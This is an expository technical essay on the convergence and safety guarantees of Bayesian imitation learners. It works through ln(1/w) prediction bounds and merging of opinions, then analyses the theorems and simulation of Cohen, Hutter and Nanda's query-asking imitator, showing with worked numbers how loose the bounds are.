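# What convergence guarantees for agents that imitate a demonstrator do and do not show about safety

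## Background: learning from a demonstrator, and what "converges" means

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying someone who already acts well. It learns from a record of what that person did in various situations, so nobody has to write down a goal or a reward. The method is appealing for safety because a system that acts like a careful person should be about as safe as that person.

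Some learners keep a probability distribution over the ways the demonstrator might behave, update it by Bayes' rule and act on it. Under stated conditions, their predictions or behaviour provably approach the demonstrator's. How much safety this provides depends on what approaches what, in which sense, and in which situations. Whether the system has learned the demonstrator's objective (whatever her choices are directed at) or only her choices is a separate question.

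### The setting, and one update

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a sales rep at a software company who deals with potential clients by email. They chose it because a relationship with a client cannot start over. Suppose the company wants a program to take over part of her correspondence. She is the demonstrator and the program is the imitator. Each reply is an action, each email from a client is an observation, and the history is everything done and observed so far. A policy gives the probability of each possible action after each history. The rep and the program each have a policy, even if she could never write hers down. The environment is whatever produces the next observation, given the history and the latest action. In this example, it includes the clients, their employers and anything else that affects what the clients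 write. Both policy and environment may depend on the whole history, so a client offended in March can still be cold in June.

The program is not given her policy. It has a finite or countable list of candidate policies, called a hypothesis class, and assigns each one a prior weight, the probability that it is her policy before any data arrive. The weights sum to 1. The program predicts her next reply with the weighted average of the candidates' predictions, usually called the Bayesian mixture.

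Suppose clients regularly ask the demonstrator for a discount, and the class holds three policies, which grant it with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their prior weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the mixture gives a discount probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46. When she grants one, Bayes' rule multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to granting it, then divides by 0.46. The new weights, called the posterior, are about 0.39, 0.54 and 0.07, and the mixture's probability of a discount next time rises to about 0.63.

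A candidate policy with prior weight zero keeps weight zero whatever the demonstrator does, so updating can never add a policy that the class left out. Only the demonstrator's actions count as evidence, so in the design of Cohen and colleagues, the posterior changes only at steps where she chose the action. A program that also updated on its own actions would be treating its output as data about her.

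### The ln(1/w) bound

The mixture's probability of two discounts in a row is 0.46 × 0.63 = 0.29. The weighted average of the three policies' probabilities for the pair is also 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.29. Updating the weights step by step and multiplying the predictions always gives the same answer as averaging the policies' probabilities for the whole sequence using the prior weights.

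Write $p$ for the true distribution, $m$ for the mixture and $w$ for the prior weight of the truth. The average contains the term $w\,p(x)$, and the other terms cannot be negative, so for every finite sequence $x$

$$m(x) \ge w\,p(x).$$

The classic theory rests entirely on this inequality. Hutter calls it the mixture's most interesting property in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*. It requires $w > 0$, which is the assumption of realizability, meaning that the truth is a member of the class.

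The theorem measures error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At step $t$, after the history $x_{<t}$, it is

$$d_t = \sum_{a} p(a \mid x_{<t}) \, \ln \frac{p(a \mid x_{<t})}{m(a \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the mixture gives little probability to something likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The theorem is that the expected divergences from truth to prediction, summed over an infinite future, total at most $\ln(1/w)$.

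The derivation, which *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* sets out in full, is short. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of one-step probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[d_t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{m(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln \frac{p(x_{1:n})}{m(x_{1:n})}\right] \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w}.$$

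The right-hand side does not contain $n$, so the bound still holds as $n$ goes to infinity. Ray Solomonoff proved an earlier version in 1978, for squared differences between probabilities, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives that version for the class of all computable distributions.

The argument so far is about prediction, where nobody acts on the forecasts. It also applies to the sales rep as long as she writes every reply, because the clients' emails then contribute the same factor to $p$ and to $m$. That factor cancels in the ratio, leaving only the factors for her choices. Once the program writes some of the replies, the argument no longer applies as it stands.

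### What fits in the budget

If her policy is deterministic, with exactly one reply for each history, the divergence at each step is $-\ln$ of the probability that the mixture gave to her actual reply. The total stays under $\ln(1/w)$ on every run, not only on average. With $w = 2^{-20}$, roughly one in a million, the total is at most about 13.86 nats.

| Probability given to her actual reply | Cost in nats | Steps of this kind that fit |
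|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1,379 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 13.816 | 1 |

The theorem therefore allows two steps at which the mixture gives probability 0.001 to the demonstrator's actual response. A program that drew its reply from the mixture would very probably get both wrong. The theorem also doesn't limit when those steps occur. A rival policy that agrees with the demonstrator's for ten years loses no weight relative to it during that time, and can still dominate the mixture when the two first differ.

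*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) states that the universal mixture has strong bounds on total error but only weak bounds on the error at any single step. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) calls convergence "fast" in the sense that the expected number of steps with error above a threshold $\varepsilon$ is at most $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{w}$. This bound does not specify when those steps occur.

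By Hutter's argument, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong replies also sum to at most $\ln(1/w)$. A program that sampled each reply, and then saw the demonstrator's correct reply before going on, would average fewer than 14 mistakes in total. That is very good if the mistakes are typos, but it may not be if they are wrong instructions to a bank, because nats measure how improbable an event was under the mixture, not how much damage it did.

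A prior weight of $2^{-20}$ is also generous. One possible class that Cohen and colleagues suggest is all programs that compute a policy, with weights proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$. Each extra bit in the shortest program for her policy then adds 0.69 nats to the bound. If that program took a million bits (125 kilobytes, small for a description of a person), the bound would be about 693,000 nats, or some 100,000 errors of the 0.001 kind. The real total could be far lower, but an upper bound that large gives no reassurance about a particular reply.

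For a demonstrator who sometimes varies her answers, the bound holds only in expectation, and an unlucky run can exceed it by an amount that depends heavily on how error is measured. The squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_a (\sqrt{m(a)} - \sqrt{p(a)})^2$, is much less sensitive to tiny probabilities than the divergence is. Hutter reports that the sum of these distances exceeds $\ln(1/w)$ by $c$ with probability at most $e^{-c/2}$. With $w = 2^{-20}$, the sum therefore stays below about 23 on 99% of runs. For the divergence, the bound in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) is about 333 nats at the same confidence. Part of this gap comes from the divergence itself rather than from a loose proof, since the paper gives a class of just two hypotheses in which the total divergence on the worst fraction $\delta$ of runs grows like the square of $\ln(1/\delta)$.

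The same paper shows that, after some history, the expected future total is at most $\ln(1/w')$, where $w'$ is the posterior weight of the true policy at that point. In the discount example, if her policy is the one that grants with probability 0.9, the bound starts at $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats and falls to 0.94 once she grants the first request. Had she refused, which she does one time in ten, it would have risen to 3.30. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the bound can never rise. A company that needs the imitator cannot compute $w'$, because that requires knowing which policy in the class is the true one.

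Classes with a continuous parameter need a different argument, because no single parameter value has positive weight. Under mild regularity conditions, Hutter gives a bound on the total that grows like $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of steps. The total is no longer finite, but the average per step still goes to zero.

### Merging over the whole future

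The $\ln(1/w)$ bound limits the total error in the learner's next-step predictions. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 covers predictions of the entire remaining future. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states and proves it. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under the learner's distribution must also have probability zero under the truth. A mixture whose class contains the truth meets this condition, since $m(x) \ge w\,p(x)$ is a stronger property. If the condition holds, then with probability 1 under the truth, the total variation distance between the learner's and the true distribution over the entire remaining future goes to zero. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

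"Any event" here includes events that no finite record could confirm. The standard example, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) works through, is the claim that all ravens are black. If the claim is true, a mixture containing the truth gives it a probability that approaches 1, although nobody ever sees all the ravens. An equivalent claim in the office would be that the sales rep never shows one client another client's prices.

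The proof tracks a ratio: the probability that the true distribution assigns to the data so far, divided by the probability that the learner assigns to it. Under the learner's distribution this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, and a martingale that cannot go negative converges to a limit. Under the true distribution that limit is positive. The distance between the two forecasts of the future equals how much the learner expects the ratio still to move, divided by twice the ratio's current value. The expected movement shrinks to zero while the ratio stays away from zero, so the distance between the forecasts also goes to zero.

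The Blackwell-Dubins theorem gives no rate of convergence, and forecasts of the entire future can take much longer to agree than forecasts of the next step. QuantEcon simulates two Bayesian observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting about 11% heads, the other about 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.011, but the distance between their forecasts of the entire future is still 0.23. The theorem does not cover this simulation, because each observer spreads the prior over all possible biases and so assigns probability zero to the frequency settling at exactly 0.65. Showing that their forecasts merge requires another theorem (Bernstein–von Mises).

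Weak merging is a weaker notion that requires agreement only about the next few steps. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, also studied "almost weak merging", which allows the learner to be wrong on a vanishing fraction of steps. In an example adapted from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the same observation occurs at every step, and the learner predicts it with certainty except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it assigns probability ½. The fraction of bad steps goes to zero, but there are infinitely many of them. A mixture with positive weight on the truth cannot behave like this, because each bad step would add 0.69 nats to its total log loss, which must stay finite.

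Economists call this kind of condition a "grain of truth". In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use it as the basis for a theory of agents that predict both their own actions and their surroundings. They value it because it lets predictions converge without any assumption that the world is stationary or that the past and future resemble each other, which also makes it attractive in imitation. But they treat it as hard to satisfy for any interesting class.

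### Which convergence?

Two imitators can both be "safe in the limit", meaning that their risk of sending a ruinous reply goes to zero, and still differ greatly in how likely they are to ever send one. In one example, the risk at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$ for the first imitator and $1/(t+1)^2$ for the second, and the steps are independent. The probability that the first has sent no ruinous reply after $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, or one in a thousand after 999 emails. For the second, this probability never drops below ½, because the sum of its risks is finite, while the sum for the first is infinite. Cohen and colleagues make the point about imitation directly, noting that for events to unfold as they would have under the demonstrator, the imitator's errors must be small over its whole lifetime, not only in the limit.

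The imitator with risk $1/(t+1)$ also shows how the probabilistic senses of "converges" differ. Let the error be 1 at a step with a ruinous reply and 0 otherwise. This error converges to zero in probability, meaning that the chance of an error above any fixed size goes to zero. It also converges in expectation. It does not converge almost surely, which would require the error to go to zero along the run itself with probability 1, because with probability 1 the imitator gives infinitely many ruinous replies. Hutter uses a stronger notion, convergence "in mean sum", where the expected squared errors have a finite total. It implies all the others. The $\ln(1/w)$ bound establishes convergence in this sense and also limits the expected number of large errors. With $w = 2^{-20}$, the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability for a given reply is off by more than 0.1 is at most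 1,386.

Each of these statements is relative to some source of histories. In the classic theorem, the expectation is over histories that the true distribution generates, so the theorem does not constrain predictions on any others. This is called on-policy convergence, because predictions become correct along the histories that actually occur. Suppose two candidate policies differ only in how they answer a client who threatens to sue, and no client of the sales rep ever does. No amount of her correspondence will show which policy is hers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves an on-policy result for agents that pursue reward. An agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth, but the theorem does not extend to policies it never follows. This limit matters for an imitator because a single uncharacteristic reply may prompt an email that the sales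 rep never had to answer.

Even on histories that do occur, the mixture can greatly overstate the probability of rare actions. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses. At step $t$ the true one gives a certain symbol probability $\frac{1}{2}t^{-3}$ and the rival gives it $\frac{1}{2}t^{-2}$, and the symbol never appears. The mixture's probability for the symbol goes to zero, so its difference from the true probability vanishes, but its ratio to the true probability grows without limit. With equal prior weights, the mixture overstates the probability by a factor of more than 400 at step 1,000. If the symbol stands for a catastrophic action, both probabilities are tiny, but the imitator is still much more likely to take that action than a demonstrator who would take it one time in a billion.

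It also matters whether predictions or actions converge, because neither guarantees the other. A program that correctly predicts that she grants a discount 60% of the time, but always picks the most likely reply, will grant one every time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of matching guesses without accurate predictions. One forecaster puts the chance of a 1 at ¼ and another correctly puts it at ⅓. Both always guess 0, so they make the same number of errors even though their beliefs stay different.

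Accurate predictions do not by themselves guarantee similar outcomes. Hutter proves that good predictions lead to good decisions when the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. If someone who knew the truth would lose 100 in total, a decision-maker using the mixture with $w = 2^{-20}$ expects to lose at most about 90 more. But the theorem assumes that decisions do not influence the environment. This is reasonable for weather forecasting but not for answering email, because replies affect what happens next. Cohen and colleagues write that "the purpose of imitation learning is for events to unfold similarly", and a guarantee about events has to account for the environment.

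### Two things called approximation

An imitator approximates the demonstrator when its policy is close to hers in one of these senses. Separately, its computation may approximate the posterior, and usually must, because the universal mixture over all computable hypotheses is incomputable and exact sums over large classes are impractical. Approximate inference includes any substitute for the exact posterior, from keeping a short list of the best hypotheses to training a neural network on her old emails. Neither kind of approximation guarantees the other. An imitator that computes the exact posterior may never come close to her policy if the hypothesis class lacks it, and a crude computation may happen to produce a policy close to hers.

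Keeping only a short list of hypotheses already weakens the error bounds in theory. Cohen and colleagues observe that bounds for the full mixture tend to scale with $\ln(1/w)$, whereas bounds for a predictor that uses only the single most probable hypothesis tend to scale with $1/w$. At $w = 2^{-20}$, leaving constants aside, the first bound is about 14 and the second is a little over a million. Their imitator keeps the top few hypotheses and asks the demonstrator for help when these disagree, and its bounds scale with $1/w$.

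## A Bayesian imitator that asks for help, and its five theorems

An imitator that writes some of the replies itself faces two problems that the classic bounds don't solve. Its replies affect which emails arrive next, and it learns nothing new about the demonstrator while it is writing. Cohen and colleagues handle both with queries, steps at which the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action. Their program has no separate training phase. At first it has little data on the demonstrator, so it queries often. The theorems concern how quickly queries become rarer, and how much events can differ from what would have happened if the demonstrator had written every reply.

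### How the program chooses

Let $q_k = 1$ if the demonstrator chose the action $a_k$ at step $k$, and $q_k = 0$ if the program did. After history $h$, a candidate policy $\pi$ has posterior weight

$$w(\pi \mid h) \;\propto\; w(\pi) \prod_{k \,:\, q_k = 1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}),$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$. The product skips the program's own actions. The program ranks the policies by posterior weight, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, and keeps a top set. How many it keeps depends on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that the programmers choose beforehand. The policy in $n$th place is in the top set if

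$$w(\pi_n \mid h) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h).$$

A smaller $\alpha$ lets more policies into the top set. The set never has more than $1/\alpha$ members, because the policy ranked $n$th holds at most $1/n$ of the combined weight of the first $n$.

For each action, the program then takes the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it. These minima usually add up to less than 1, and the program spends the remainder on a query:

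$$i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \text{top set}} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a i(a \mid h).$$

Here $i(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the program takes action $a$ on its own, and $\theta(h)$ is the probability that it queries. Cohen and colleagues adapted the minimum from a pessimistic reinforcement learner that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020.

The three discount policies illustrate the rule. They grant a discount with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and have prior weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the program behaves as follows.

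| Her answers so far | Posterior weights | Top set | Grants alone | Refuses alone | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Granted | 0.39, 0.54, 0.07 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Granted, then refused | 0.11, 0.74, 0.16 | All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Granted six times | 0.93, 0.07, 0.00 | 0.9 only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

At the start, the least generous policy grants with probability 0.1 and the most generous one refuses with probability 0.1, so the program acts alone one time in five. One granted discount lowers the least generous policy's posterior weight to 0.07. A third-ranked policy needs 0.1 to stay in the top set, so this one drops out and the query probability halves. A refusal then raises its weight enough for it to return. Policies that drop out can return in this way as long as the program keeps querying.

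After six grants in a row, only one policy is left and the minima add up to 1, so the program never asks about discounts again and its posterior stops changing. If the demonstrator's true policy were the one that grants half the time, there would still be a 1/64 chance that she would grant the first six requests that reach her, and the program would then grant 90% of discounts permanently. The theorems allow runs like this, but one of them limits their probability.

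### The inequality that does most of the work

Write $d(a \mid h)$ for the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ after history $h$, and assume that her policy is in the hypothesis class with prior weight $w$. While her policy is in the top set, the minimum over that set cannot exceed her own probability, so $i(a \mid h) \le d(a \mid h)$. The program can also end up with action $a$ by querying, which adds $\theta(h)\,d(a \mid h)$. The total probability of the action is therefore

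$$i(a \mid h) + \theta(h)\, d(a \mid h) \;\le\; \bigl(1 + \theta(h)\bigr)\, d(a \mid h).$$

In the second row of the table, suppose her policy is the generous one, so she refuses with probability 0.1. The program's total is then 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, which is 1.4 times her probability and the most the inequality permits.

If the demonstrator would never take some action after a given history, the right-hand side is zero, so the program never takes it either. This holds however many other policies in the class give that action a high probability, and however much weight they have.

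If the demonstrator is deterministic, every action except hers has probability zero, so the action taken is the one she would have chosen, whether the program acts alone or queries. Her policy also stays in the top set, provided $\alpha$ is below $w$, because a policy that gives probability 1 to each of her choices never loses weight. The imitation is therefore exact from the first step, and the only drawback is the number of queries.

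The guarantee is weaker for a demonstrator who varies her answers. At any one step the program can at most double the probability of an action. Suppose she gives a ruinous reply with probability at most $\delta$ after every possible history, including odd ones that only the program would have brought about. Then the program sends a ruinous reply within $t$ steps with probability at most $2\delta t$, plus the probability that her policy ever leaves the top set. For $\delta$ of one in a billion and 100 steps, the first term is $2 \times 10^{-7}$. The condition on her replies is demanding, because someone who is careful in ordinary correspondence may be much less careful at the end of a bizarre exchange.

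Without that condition, one has to compare whole sequences of events, and the factor compounds with each event. If $\theta$ stayed at 0.4 while ten clients asked for discounts, the program would refuse all ten with probability $0.14^{10}$, about 29 times the demonstrator's $0.1^{10}$. Over 100 requests, the ratio would be about $4 \times 10^{14}$.

### How likely the truth is to stay in the top set

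All of this depends on the event, which Cohen and colleagues call $E$, that the demonstrator's policy is in the top set at every step. Theorem 2 bounds its probability:

$$P(E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

If $\alpha$ is a hundredth of the true policy's prior weight, the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 99%.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight. In the discount example with the generous demonstrator, this starts at 1/0.2 = 5. If the program queries, she grants the discount with probability 0.9, which lowers the inverse weight to 2.56, and refuses with probability 0.1, which raises it to 27. The average, 0.9 × 2.56 + 0.1 × 27, is 5 again. When the program acts alone, the weight does not change. The expected next value of the inverse weight therefore never exceeds its current value. By a standard inequality for such processes,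 if the inverse weight starts at $1/w$, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. Until it does, the true policy's posterior weight is above $\alpha$, which is enough to keep the policy in the top set.

The bound does not depend on the number of steps, the number of actions, or the environment. Together with the inequality above, it implies that the program's chance of ever taking an action that the demonstrator would never take in the same situation is at most $\alpha/w$.

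### Queries fade, and the program's own choices converge

An imitator that always asks imitates perfectly, so these guarantees are only interesting if the queries become rare. Theorem 1 bounds the query probabilities $\theta_t$ over the program's whole lifetime. Write $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of possible actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^{\,3}\right] \;\le\; s, \qquad \text{where} \quad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

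The query probability must go to zero, or the sum of its cubes would be infinite. But the theorem still allows many queries, because cubing makes small probabilities much smaller. If $\theta_t$ fell like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the program would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and would never stop asking. In general, the expected number of queries in $t$ steps is at most $t^{2/3}s^{1/3}$, which is a fraction $(s/t)^{1/3}$ of all steps.

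An agent can safely let its query rate approach zero only if the demonstrator is restricted in some way. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either query the demonstrator constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the demonstrator's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard online sense, the agent's query rate and its shortfall against the demonstrator can both approach zero.

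Theorem 3 turns fading queries into convergence of actions. For $\alpha < w$, and given $E$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left(\sum_a \bigl|\, i(a \mid h_{<t}) - d(a \mid h_{<t}) \,\bigr|\right)^{3} \,\middle|\, E\right] \;\le\; \frac{s}{1 - \alpha/w}.$$

This needs almost no extra proof. While the truth is in the top set, each $i(a \mid h)$ is at most $d(a \mid h)$, and the shortfalls add up to the query probability $\theta(h)$. This sum is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, so the distance goes to zero when the query probability does. Cohen and colleagues call this convergence "in mean cube". It is weaker than the classic theory's convergence in mean sum, since in the $1/\sqrt{t}$ example the squares add up to infinity.

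In return, the expectation is over the histories that matter, which are those that occur when the program is acting, with all the consequences of its own replies. In the classic theorem, the demonstrator writes the whole history.

### From single actions to whole histories

The last two theorems compare the outcome of running the program with what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted throughout. They also require the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it, a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness.

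Theorem 4 bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions over all actions and observations in the first $t$ steps, given $E$:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t \;\le\; \frac{s^{1/3}\, t^{2/3}}{(1 - \alpha/w)^2} \;-\; \ln\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}\right).$$

The divergence per step goes to zero, since $t^{2/3}$ grows more slowly than $t$. The bound on the total grows without limit, unlike the fixed $\ln(1/w)$ bound for prediction. Cohen acknowledged that no amount of data would bring his bound on this divergence to zero, in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the online post that announced the paper.

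This divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the classic one. It averages over histories that the program produces, and it would be infinite if the program could produce a history that the demonstrator could not, so a finite value rules that out. It is much less sensitive to the reverse error, in which the demonstrator does something occasionally and the program does it much less often.

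Cohen and colleagues present Theorem 5 as their main result. Let $B$ be any event in the first $t$ steps, typically a bad one, and let $b$ be its probability when the demonstrator acts throughout. When the program runs instead,

$$P(B \text{ and } E) \;\le\; \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,b} \;-\; 3 \ln\ln\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3} s^{1/3}}{3\, b^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

The bound goes to zero as $b$ does, so events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the program. But the bound falls very slowly, because for tiny $b$ the denominator grows roughly like the cube of $\ln(1/b)$. Squaring $b$ doubles the logarithm, which cuts the bound by a factor of only about eight.

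Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, which is the obstacle to a simpler bound, such as $b$ times a moderate constant. The rarer an event is, the more its histories can differ from the average. A rare event could consist entirely of histories on which the candidate policies keep disagreeing and the program keeps querying far longer than usual, and on those histories the factors of $1 + \theta$ accumulate.

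Cohen and colleagues defend this kind of guarantee because it requires no limit on how bad an outcome can be, whereas earlier theory for imitators assumed a bounded loss. They argue that people already keep devastating events rare, so a rise in probability from one in a billion to 1% should cause far more concern than a rise from 1% to 2%. Controlling such increases is a sensible goal for a safety theorem, but whether Theorem 5 achieves it depends on the size of $s$.

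### Where the cube and the constant come from

The proof of Theorem 1 uses Theorem 6, which concerns pure prediction. In that setting, nobody acts and the learner sees every symbol. The top set and the minima are defined as before. If the true model has prior weight $w$, the expected squared gaps between the true probabilities and the minima add up to at most $\alpha^{-3}(24/w + 12)$.

A shortlist is harder to analyse than a full mixture because its membership changes. Each hypothesis has a score, which is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data so far, and the shortlist's sum is the total of the $n$ highest scores. If the list were fixed, the sums after each possible next symbol would add up to the current sum. They can exceed it because the best $n$ hypotheses may differ from symbol to symbol. The excess, as a fraction of the current sum and in expectation, adds up to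 at most $1/w$ over all time. The current sum is always at least $w$ times the true probability of the data, so the expected fractional excess at each step is at most $1/w$ times the excess summed over all possible data. Those summed excesses cancel between consecutive steps, leaving a total of at most 1.

Once renormalised, the shortlist's predictions diverge from the truth by a total of at most $1/w + \ln(1/w)$. The logarithm is the classic bound, and the $1/w$ is added because the list changes. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the ordinary mixture of the top $n$ hypotheses has a total squared error of at most $6/w + 3$.

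The program, however, uses the individual hypotheses on the list rather than their mixture. The mixture of the top $n$ is a weighted average of the mixture of the top $n-1$ and the hypothesis in $n$th place, so one can solve for that hypothesis. Doing so requires dividing by its share of the weight, which is at least $\alpha$ for anything in the top set, so the squared errors can grow by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. The list has up to $1/\alpha$ places, which raises the factor to $\alpha^{-3}$.

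Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from prediction to action by treating the query flag, the action and the observation at each step as three symbols in one long sequence. Each candidate policy for the demonstrator then gives a candidate for the entire process, with the program responding to her as designed. These candidates assign the same probabilities to the flags, the program's own actions and the observations, and differ only about what she does after a query. The effect of the program's replies on the clients' emails therefore cancels when the candidates are compared, just as the clients' emails did in the classic argument.

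The cube appears at the last step of the proof. The disagreement within the top set has size $\theta$, and Theorem 6 bounds its square only when the agent receives evidence, which happens with probability $\theta$. The bounded quantity is therefore $\theta \times \theta^2 = \theta^3$. The factor $|\mathcal{A}|$ comes from summing the gaps over all actions.

### Half a million models of a travel agent

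Cohen and colleagues tested the program on an invented job at a travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator tells a colleague whether it should have plenty of vegetarian options, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialities, and look good on Instagram. She says yes to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. These twelve unknown probabilities have three possible values each, which gives $3^{12}$ = 531,441 candidate policies. At each step the first client asks with probability 1/4, the other two ask with probability 1/16 each, and otherwise nobody asks. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own, so a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without one.

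With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the program queried the demonstrator an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times in $2^{15}$ = 32,768 steps over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. Clients make requests at about 12,288 of those steps, so the demonstrator handled roughly 4% of the requests. With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence upper bound on the share of runs that lose a client is still 14%.

The posterior weights that Cohen and colleagues print for step 1,000 of one run show how cautious such a small $\alpha$ makes the program. By then the demonstrator had answered the second client 44 times, and one description of that client's tastes was about 260,000 times as probable as the next. Several other descriptions were still in the top set, though. For one particular recommendation, the leading policy gave probability 0.222 and the lowest in the set gave 0.111, so the program would choose it without querying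 with probability 0.111. These minima add up to 10/27 over all sixteen possible recommendations, so the program would still have queried the other 63% of the time when this client asked.

Suppose the prior is uniform, which fits the printed weights. Then $w$ is 1/531,441, and by Theorem 2 the probability that the truth ever leaves the top set is at most $10^{-14} \times 531{,}441$, or about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. This strong guarantee covers the client who always wants a star. The other theorems give far weaker guarantees. There are 17 actions (sixteen recommendations and doing nothing), so $s = 17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12)$, or about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

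| Quantity over 32,768 steps | Bound from the theorem | Limit that holds trivially | Estimate from the simulated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of cubed query probabilities (Theorem 1) | $2 \times 10^{50}$ | 32,768 | at most about 487 |
| Divergence from the demonstrator, in nats (Theorem 4) | $6 \times 10^{19}$ | 22,713 | at most about 487 |

The trivial limits hold because a query probability cannot exceed 1, which caps the divergence at $\ln 2$ per step. The last column uses an inequality from the proof of Theorem 4. The divergence at each step is at most $\theta$, so the expected number of queries bounds the total divergence.

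The algorithm does much better here than its theorems guarantee. But the class is small, and every wrong policy in it makes mistakes often enough for ordinary requests to expose it.

### An easy case for Theorem 5

A fairer test of Theorem 5 uses numbers that favour it. Suppose there are two actions, the true policy has prior weight ½, $\alpha = 0.1$, and there are only 100 steps. Theorem 2 then allows a 20% chance that the true policy leaves the top set at some point, which is already a high risk to accept. The constant is $s = 2 \times 1{,}000 \times (48 + 12) = 120{,}000$.

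The bound in Theorem 5 is informative only when it is below 1, which requires $b$ to be below about $e^{-K}$, where $K = (t^2 s)^{1/3}$. Here $t^2 s$ is $1.2 \times 10^9$, so $K$ is 1,062.7. The theorem therefore constrains only events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about $e^{-1063}$, or $10^{-461}$. To limit the program's probability to 1%, $b$ would have to be below about $10^{-2144}$.

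The inequality from which the proof starts gives a tighter bound than Theorem 5 for about the first 360,000 steps. Each step multiplies probabilities by at most 2, so after 100 steps the program's probability of $B$ together with $E$ is at most $2^{100}\,b$. This bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires $b$ to be below about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. By the time Theorem 5 gives the tighter bound, neither bound restricts any event more likely than $e^{-250{,}000}$.

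The crude bound overstates the damage. When the top policies disagree completely and $\theta = 1$, the demonstrator makes the choice, so the true factor is 1, but the inequality allows a factor of 2. The early steps, when the program mostly asks for help, therefore contribute the most to the bound but may do no harm.

Over 100 steps in this easy case, neither bound rules out the rise from one in a billion to 1%. The $2\delta t$ bound does, but only for a demonstrator who is reliable after every history.

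### Which guarantees have usable numbers

The bound on queries is loose even for a learner that is almost certain of the right policy from the start. For Theorem 2 to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, $\alpha$ must be at most 0.01, because $w$ cannot exceed 1. Then $\alpha^{-3}$ is at least a million, and with two actions $s$ is at least 72 million. The bound on the share of steps with queries, $(s/t)^{1/3}$, is therefore no better than 100% until step 72 million, and it reaches 10% at step 72 billion at the earliest.

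Less favourable priors make $s$ far larger. With $\alpha$ fixed, $s$ grows like $1/w$, but $\alpha$ has to shrink along with $w$, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that $s$ then effectively depends on $1/w^4$. With two actions, $w = 2^{-20}$ and $\alpha = w/100$, $s$ is about $6 \times 10^{31}$.

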